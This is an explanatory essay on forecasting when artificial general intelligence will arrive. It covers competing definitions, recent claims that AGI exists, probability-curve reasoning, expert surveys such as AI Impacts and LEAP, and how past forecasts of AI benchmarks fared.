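# When will AGI arrive? What surveys, benchmarks and simulations can settle, and how to forecast when the right model is unknown

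## What is being forecast, and what would settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as humans. People disagree about when it will arrive, and whether it will. A few think it is already here, and some heads of AI companies expect it within a few years. Many forecasters give it a 50% chance of arriving by a year between the early 2030s and 2050, while others doubt that it will come this century.

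Some of that spread arises because people mean different events by "AGI", so two of them can name years far apart without contradicting each other. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, maintain that people with similar training, the same employer and the same data still end up far apart, even when they share a definition. (Their study comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation; language models drafted most of the prose and the researchers checked it.) It helps to resolve the disagreement about definitions before asking what evidence could do about the rest.

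### Three events under one name

Sarma and colleagues split the target into three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms and individuals build the capability into products and daily work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states are large enough to measure.

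These can lie decades apart. In American factories, productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after the first adoption. The gap may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than dynamos did. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help with its own rollout.

A computer scientist who says that AGI will exist by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. A laboratory could have a system in 2030 that does most cognitive work at human level, and firms could then spend fifteen years on licences, liability, retraining and new procedures before employment statistics change. The two disagree only if the economist thinks no such system will exist by 2030, or if the scientist expects major effects on jobs within a year or two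 of its arrival.

The same person can forecast one date for AI being able to do most knowledge work and a later date for it actually doing that work. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of those jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. Medians don't add exactly, but adding ten years to 2034 gives a date in the mid-2040s, and either date could fairly answer the question of when AGI will arrive.

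Economic growth is a separate question from AI capability. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. When the team asked them to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, only the AI-industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. A survey of beliefs proves nothing about growth itself, but this one shows that people can accept the premise of rapid AI progress and still doubt that it would transform the economy.

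Definitions of AGI differ even when they consider only capability. OpenAI's founding charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying which tasks count. A team led by Dan Hendrycks, whose work Sarma and colleagues summarise, scores systems on ten domains of human cognition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of experts, requires a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, that system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts for two descriptions of machines replacing human work were 69 years apart.

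### Whether the date has already passed

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would probably say AGI was created around this time, and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra had just done very well on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark. The foundation called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI.

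A similar argument followed in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic, another AI company, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made in collaboration with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no machine yet drives as a 17-year-old can after 20 hours of practice, and that robots cannot match an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Both men could be right about the facts, because LeCun's counterexamples are physical skills, which several definitions of AGI leave out. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's wording, a machine that could not drive might still qualify.

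Writers disagree about how much the vagueness matters. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers on the plain can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud and pack ropes for it, even though no single step will take them in. He thinks it is "already getting a bit misty". A piece in *Nature* in February argued that current systems count as AGI, and Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but considers the question debatable. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, is much more critical of the vagueness, and argues that promises about an undefined future are nearly impossible to check now, which keeps attention and investment flowing.

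Ord seems right about planning, since the hikers need their ropes either way. For scoring forecasts, the critic has the stronger argument. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define the term, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute works around this by settling its question according to whether more than half of its own panelists agree that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists. That gives a clear answer, but it leaves the hard part, judging whether AGI exists, to a vote.

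### A timeline is a curve

Once a forecaster has fixed a definition of AGI, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year it arrives. F(t) is the probability that AGI exists by year t. It starts low and rises fastest in the years when the forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive.

A single date leaves out most of this information. Forethought's essay reproduces a probability distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. His forecast could therefore be reported as "2028" or as "quite possibly after 2040".

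F also need not climb all the way to 1. The part left over is the never mass: the probability that AGI does not arrive at all, or not before some stated far date such as 2100. It is easiest to handle with two separate quantities:

F(t) = q × G(t)

Here q is the probability that AGI ever arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t, given that it ever does.

Suppose q = 0.7, which leaves a never mass of 0.3, and G has its median at 2045, so that G(2045) = 0.5. Then F(2045) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A forecaster with these numbers may say "2045, if it comes", but she gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by 2045. Her unconditional median, the year when F reaches 0.5, falls where G reaches 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. If her distribution has a long right tail, as most do, that year may come decades after 2045. If q is below 0.5, F never reaches 0.5 and there is no unconditional median,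 so someone with q = 0.4 has no median year even if she feels sure that AGI will come in the 2030s if it ever comes.

Published forecasts have this form more often than their headlines show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in spring 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. A straight line between the last two points puts the unconditional median at about 2057, rather than the 2050 that would appear in a headline. This estimate is rough because it multiplies group medians that no single expert may hold together, and because the remaining 20% includes arrival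 after 2100 as well as AGI never arriving.

### What it would take to settle the question

Evidence settles a question when people who started with different reasonable priors end up close together. A prior is the probability that someone gives an answer before taking the evidence into account. How far the evidence should move it depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if one answer is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival answer is true. The rule is simplest in odds:

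odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one forecaster starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of AGI by 2035 and another starts at 1 to 9. Both then see evidence that is three times as probable if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not. The first moves to 27 to 1, or 96%, and the second to 1 to 3, or 25%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2035. To move the second forecaster from the original 1 to 9 up to 90%, the evidence would have to be 81 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it is not.

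Four separate observations with a ratio of 3 would be enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, but only if they are independent under each answer. If scores on four benchmarks all jump because one new model is generally better, they are closer to one observation than to four.

Much of today's evidence probably has a modest likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, striking progress in automated programming might have a 90% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 60% chance if it arrives around 2050. The progress seen so far would then favour the earlier date by a factor of 1.5. Forethought's essay argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us. That is itself a forecast about future evidence, and a result far more likely under one arrival date than another could overturn it.

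No single date can show that AGI will never come, although its arrival could settle the question quickly if the threshold were agreed. The forecaster with q = 0.7 and a conditional median of 2045 gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 if it ever arrives. If 2045 passes without AGI, that outcome was certain under "never" and had a 50% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and her probability of "never" rises from 30% to 46%. If she had given AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2045, assuming it ever arrives, the ratio would be 10 and her probability of "never" would rise to 81%. In both cases, she still assigns some probability to a later arrival.

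Medical statisticians face this problem when they use the same formula for patients who may or may not relapse. In their "mixture cure model", as *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* sets it out, a patient is susceptible with probability p and otherwise has an infinite time to relapse. A relapse shows that the patient was not cured, but a patient who has not relapsed may be cured or may relapse later. *No cure for cure models* describes inferring behaviour at infinity from the tail of finite follow-up data as "wishful thinking". A trial at least has many patients, so a long flat stretch in the survival curve can hint at a cured group. AGI is a single case, so the probability that it never arrives has to come largely from arguments and priors.

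### Unknown numbers and unknown shapes

Suppose some measure of AI ability stands at 1 today and doubles every year, and AGI needs a score of 2,000. The measure will reach that score in about 11 years. If it doubles every 15 months instead, it will take just under 14 years. A forecaster who takes the form of the model as given, here steady doubling, but doesn't know the doubling time faces parameter uncertainty. More data will usually reduce it.

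But the curve may not be an exponential. Growth often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling here is 1,000, AGI never arrives by this route. Not knowing which shape is right is structural uncertainty, and early data do little to reduce it:

| Years from now | Steady doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
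| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by about 3%, which an ordinary measurement error would hide. The likelihood ratio between "in about 11 years" and "never" is therefore close to 1 after five years of data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) makes the general point that the early part of an S-curve reveals a good deal about its growth rate but very little about its ceiling or turning point, and that a little noise in the early data leaves both very uncertain.

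A forecaster who runs only the exponential model, with a careful range of doubling times, will get a range of about three years and may mistake it for all of her uncertainty. She can add the S-curve and weight the two models, but some probability also belongs to a model that nobody has written down, which she cannot add. Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten forecast, attributes part of the chance of a date after 2045 to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

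## Surveys of experts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about timelines since 2016. It calls its Expert Survey on Progress in AI the largest and longest-running survey of its kind. In the latest round, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2098.

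Both headline years are derived from respondents' answers in several steps, some of which can move the date by decades.

### From a questionnaire to a date

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team invited around 20,000 people to the 2023 round, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues for AI research. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to take part. The team paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders, and 2,778 people, or 15%, answered.

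That rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size. It matters more whether respondents expect different dates from non-respondents. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

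Each respondent sees a random subset of the questions. The timing questions come in two versions. In the fixed-years version, a respondent gives the probability that AI will reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for the question about occupations). In the fixed-probabilities version, she gives the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, she supplies three points on her timeline, the curve F(t) that gives the probability of arrival by year t.

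Three points are not a curve, so the analysts have to draw one. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a flexible hump with a long right tail. The probability it gives to arrival around t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the hump and θ stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to her three points. Two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not a third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that in the worst cases the procedure fits two of the points and ignores the other. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Her one-in-ten chance of something later had become one in 5,000.

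These bad fits have little effect on the average of thousands of curves. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points, the group forecast barely changed.

Finally, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities on all the fitted curves for each future year. The headline date is the year when that mean crosses 50%. It can differ from the year the typical researcher would name, because the mean probability can be far from the median. Suppose five respondents put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 34%, although the middle respondent says 10%.

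### What the rounds found

AI Impacts asks experts about two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Both targets depend on what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. For HLMI, AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their forecasts should leave out the chance that a war or a collapse stops research.

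In the first round, in 2016, 352 researchers took part and the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2061. The later rounds gave these dates for a 50% chance:

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round. AI Impacts put the 2024 questions to researchers in December of that year but did not publish the answers until September 2026. The dates in the last row are those that the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reported. (Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.)

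The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. The larger move, of 13 years, was between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six between those rounds, so some of the change could reflect who answered. The wider pool probably doesn't explain most of it, since the 2024 round drew on the same six venues as 2023 and its date was another five years earlier.

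For the 2024 round the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the team warns that the sample does not represent all AI experts or the AI industry. It thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its names. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, a long time given that the previous two rounds had moved the date by 18 years.

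Dates from other surveys are not always comparable with this series, even when the surveys use the same term. An older questionnaire by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

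### The same question asked differently

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is hard to defend. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do the tasks that make up surgery, teaching or selling shoes, and therefore those jobs. So FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. The forecasts show the reverse in every survey round in the table.

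The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, discussed the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". *Portfolio* reports that the survey's own team cannot say why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute. The word "occupation" may make respondents think of licences, customers and trade unions, and so answer about adoption, which the question did not cover. Or "every task" may bring to mind the tasks that researchers already test machines on. Either reading would make the answers more consistent, but it would also mean that at least one of the two dates does not forecast what its definition describes.

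Adamczewski prints the answers from 2023 as respondents gave them, before any curve-fitting. These are the medians:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years (fixed years) | 30% | 2% |

The contradiction is already in the answers people typed, so the gamma curves and the averaging didn't create it. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that optimists happened to get one question and pessimists the other.

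The table contains a second inconsistency. In the HLMI column, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 2043, 20 years after the survey. Respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI, but asking for a probability instead of a year made the forecast two decades later.

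The effect is at least as strong for a familiar job, retail salesperson, as it is for HLMI. When people were asked for the year by which the job would have a 50% chance of being automated, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among those asked instead for the probability by 2043, the median was 50%, an answer that would have been near the late end of the first group.

AI Impacts has known about this sensitivity since its earlier rounds, so it keeps using both versions of the question. Pooling the answers gives a date between the two. This sensibly avoids depending on one arbitrary wording, but the pooled date is not necessarily more accurate than either of the others. The answers don't show which version better reflects what respondents believe, or whether they had a definite belief about the year before they were asked.

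### Twenty-six years from the same answers

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much a forecast can depend on the method used to analyze the survey answers. He made two changes with large effects. He combined HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, arguing that both describe full automation and that the press had reported the earlier HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean.

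The published HLMI curve from 2023 reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. His combined curve reaches the same levels in 2048, 2073 and 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later, although the respondents' answers are unchanged.

The mean and the median differ because opinion is lopsided. In the FAOL data for 2040, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities, and a minority give high ones that pull the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one big cluster near zero and another near 100%, so a mean that falls between them describes a view few researchers hold. By 2500 the mean is below the median, because most of the fitted curves are close to certainty and the remaining low ones pull the mean down. This is why the published FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

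Taking the median makes the group look more confident, because it ignores how far the dissenters are from the rest. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and moderate confidence in combining the two targets. Both 2047 and 2073 are therefore defensible summaries of the same answers. Choosing between them depends on how one thinks opinions should be combined, which a survey cannot settle.

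He would prefer that people not quote a single year. His suggested summary is that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. He also wants the spread of opinion shown beside it. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by putting new questions to the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and superforecasters answer alongside them. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for two forecasts about AGI: the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does.

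Superforecasters and experts gave the same median answer to the first part, 80%. For the second part, the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047 instead of 2050. Multiplying the experts' median answers to the two parts gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Multiplying a group's median answers in this way can give the wrong median forecast, even though the multiplication is correct for each person. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 a chance of 40%, 80% and 95%. Assuming it arrives before 2100, they put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 50%, 80% and 20%, respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 64% and 19%, with a median of 20%, so multiplying the medians doubles the group's forecast. The error disappears if the panelists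 who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. That seems plausible, but we can't confirm it from the published medians.

The definition in the Institute's report is also inconsistent. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's bar is higher, so a panelist who had it in mind could reasonably have given a later year.

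The results are also hard to reconcile with those of AI Impacts. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so in most respects it seems to be a higher bar than LEAP's AGI, although LEAP adds requirements such as commercial availability and a vote by the panel. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put HLMI at 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. The LEAP experts were a different group, but they answered 16 months later, after more progress in AI.

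### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP often asks about distant or fuzzy events by having panelists predict the panel's future judgement. The Institute can then score the answers, but they are easy to misread, and an earlier report from the same panel misstated one. LEAP had described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that the world most closely matched each one. The average expert's answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

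Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a writer who goes by titotal, objected that these are different quantities. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 23%. Another who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the whole panel to agree on whether it happened, would give the same answer, so readers can't infer either forecaster's probability of rapid progress from the answer alone.

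The Institute accepted the point and changed its report. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say" the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The 2026 AGI question is better designed because panelists estimate the probability of a definite event, that a majority will agree AGI exists, rather than an expected share. Part of the objection still applies. Panelists might agree that AGI exists because the word has become fashionable, or they might refuse to agree for years after a system has met the written definition, as people who have spent their careers on hard problems sometimes do. A vote in the 2080s would also come from a panel that no one has recruited yet. A careful panelist therefore has to forecast both the technology and how future panelists will vote.

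### How surveys record "never"

Someone who believes AGI will never arrive has trouble filling in most of these questionnaires. The fixed-probabilities version asks for the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 90%. A respondent who thinks AGI has a 70% chance of ever arriving can't name such a year, because her probability never rises above 70%.

In the 2023 survey, a few respondents probably entered very large numbers to mean "never". The median number of years until a 10% chance of FAOL was 40, and about 85% of the answers were 100 years or less, but the mean was about 508,000 years. For the mean to be that high, the highest 15% of answers must average more than three million years, which is too far ahead to be a literal forecast.

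The fixed-years version also hides the same opinion. A person who writes 0% for the next 50 years may expect FAOL in 200 years or not at all. At least 15% of respondents wrote 0%. The curve-fitting then treats every "never" as "very late", because a gamma distribution always approaches 100% over time.

Some polls include "never" as an answer option. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Four respondents (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved, 22.3% said that it already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Just over half of the sample thought that reaching AGI would take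 a fundamental breakthrough.

The 3.9% is the share of researchers who ticked "never", not the probability they gave it. Each person could tick only the answer they favoured most. If all 103 had given "never" a 20% chance and some earlier date a higher one, nobody would have ticked "never". LEAP's two-part question handles this better because its first part lets an expert put 20% on "not before 2100" and still forecast a year, though that 20% may include arrival after 2100 as well as "never".

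### Opinion as evidence

Surveys show changes in opinion more reliably than its level, because a bias that stays constant doesn't hide the direction of change. Almost all the AI Impacts questions have stayed identical from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the distortions from wording should be roughly constant. Between 2022 and 2024 the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the FAOL date 66 years earlier, so respondents came to expect both sooner, whatever they mean by the two terms.

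Panels can measure such shifts more finely than separate samples can, because they question the same people again and so show how many moved in each direction. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Across experts, superforecasters and the public together, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point.

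Inferring a date from these opinions is much harder. A survey result favours one arrival date over another only if researchers would answer differently depending on which was true. Suppose there are two possible worlds that look alike up to 2024, and AGI arrives in 2045 in one and in 2100 in the other. Researchers in both have read the same papers and would give much the same answers, so the likelihood ratio between the two dates would be close to 1. Expertise might let researchers see early signs of which path is real, but they should then see those signs however the question is worded. In practice, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the group's answer from 2042 to 2098.

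In the FAQ, Grace also calls the predicted dates inconsistent and unreliable. She notes that experts disagree so widely that the average expert must be fairly inaccurate, though the group as a whole might still do well. She defends the survey partly by arguing that policy has to rest on someone's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of the people in charge.

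That is a fair reason to survey experts. The answers are evidence that AI researchers don't regard human-level machines as fantasy, and anyone who is certain that AGI is centuries away has to explain why so many people in the field disagree. The answers are much less useful for choosing between 2045 and 2075, because the same 2023 responses can produce either year. Whether the group's judgement deserves more trust than that depends on how accurately it predicts nearer events. In 2023, for example, it gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a working payment site from scratch by 2028.

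## How past forecasts of AI progress have fared

Researchers can score that forecast in 2028, and they have already scored many others about AI. If the most accurate forecasters shared a view about when AGI will arrive, everyone else would have a reason to adopt it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, suggested a test of this kind, since respondents expected many of the survey's milestones within a decade. It also cited a long-running study in which experts on politics predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

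The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Calibration is a property of many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen.

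There is no accepted way to score forecasts of AGI, because it can arrive only once and has no agreed test. Sarma and colleagues add that accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vaguely defined ones. There is also no evidence on whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast, when they make predictions about AGI.

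### The older predictions

Most early predictions of human-level AI were informal remarks about a loosely described target. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a timeline, and found that the predicted dates tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also concluded that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues).

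The clustering of forecasts around twenty years away looks like a bias. Twenty years is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction. If forecasters were tracking a real date, the predicted wait should shrink as that date approached.

Ninety-five predictions are weak evidence for this. If a third of them fell inside the window, sampling error alone would leave that share uncertain by almost ten percentage points either way. The sample also wasn't random, because people who publish a date may differ from those who don't, and people who read one another don't form independent opinions. The comparison with failed predictions is weak too, because only predictions whose dates have passed can have failed, and those over-represent people who expected AI soon.

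Later surveys don't fit a fixed twenty-year gap either. The AI Impacts date for HLMI was 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 17 in December 2024. The gap shrank by about 28 years in roughly eight years. The last two figures fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, as does the LEAP experts' 2050, so a sceptic can still say that expert forecasts have moved to the usual number of years ahead.

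### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict the values of various measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. Most of the 421 forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, far sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

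Forecasters could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column of the table gives the share of these intervals that contained the result.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
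| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 72% and on FrontierMath to 24%. This made the survey's starting values out of date and the later forecasts easier.

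On the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, very close to the intended rate. But more than a hundred intervals for the same result amount to only one test. If one laboratory had released a much better model in December, most of the forecasters' intervals would have missed the result. Forecasters did make a shared error on revenue, where the median forecast was close to half the true figure.

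Epoch AI then compared the scores of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The early group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the later group averaged +0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would occur 39% of the time (p = 0.39), so the scores are no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

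The comparison doesn't cover the wider dispute over when AGI will arrive, though, because hardly anyone in the survey could have thought it was fifty years away. Since 90% of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s.

### When benchmarks outran the forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a more varied group of 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons debated and forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

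The specialists and the superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI went on to achieve, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The biggest surprise was gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

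Each of the four results favoured the specialists by a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. The product of these ratios is about 65, which overstates the specialists' advantage because the same general improvement in language models raised all four results.

Overall, specialists forecasting within their own fields scored almost the same as the superforecasters, partly because they expected too much of climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists seem to have expected faster progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate.

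The tournament also comes closest to directly testing whether a track record shows whom to believe about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the main risks up to 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

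LEAP, the institute's standing panel, has since had similar surprises. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented beneath the article that the test set held only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, which makes the jump look smaller.

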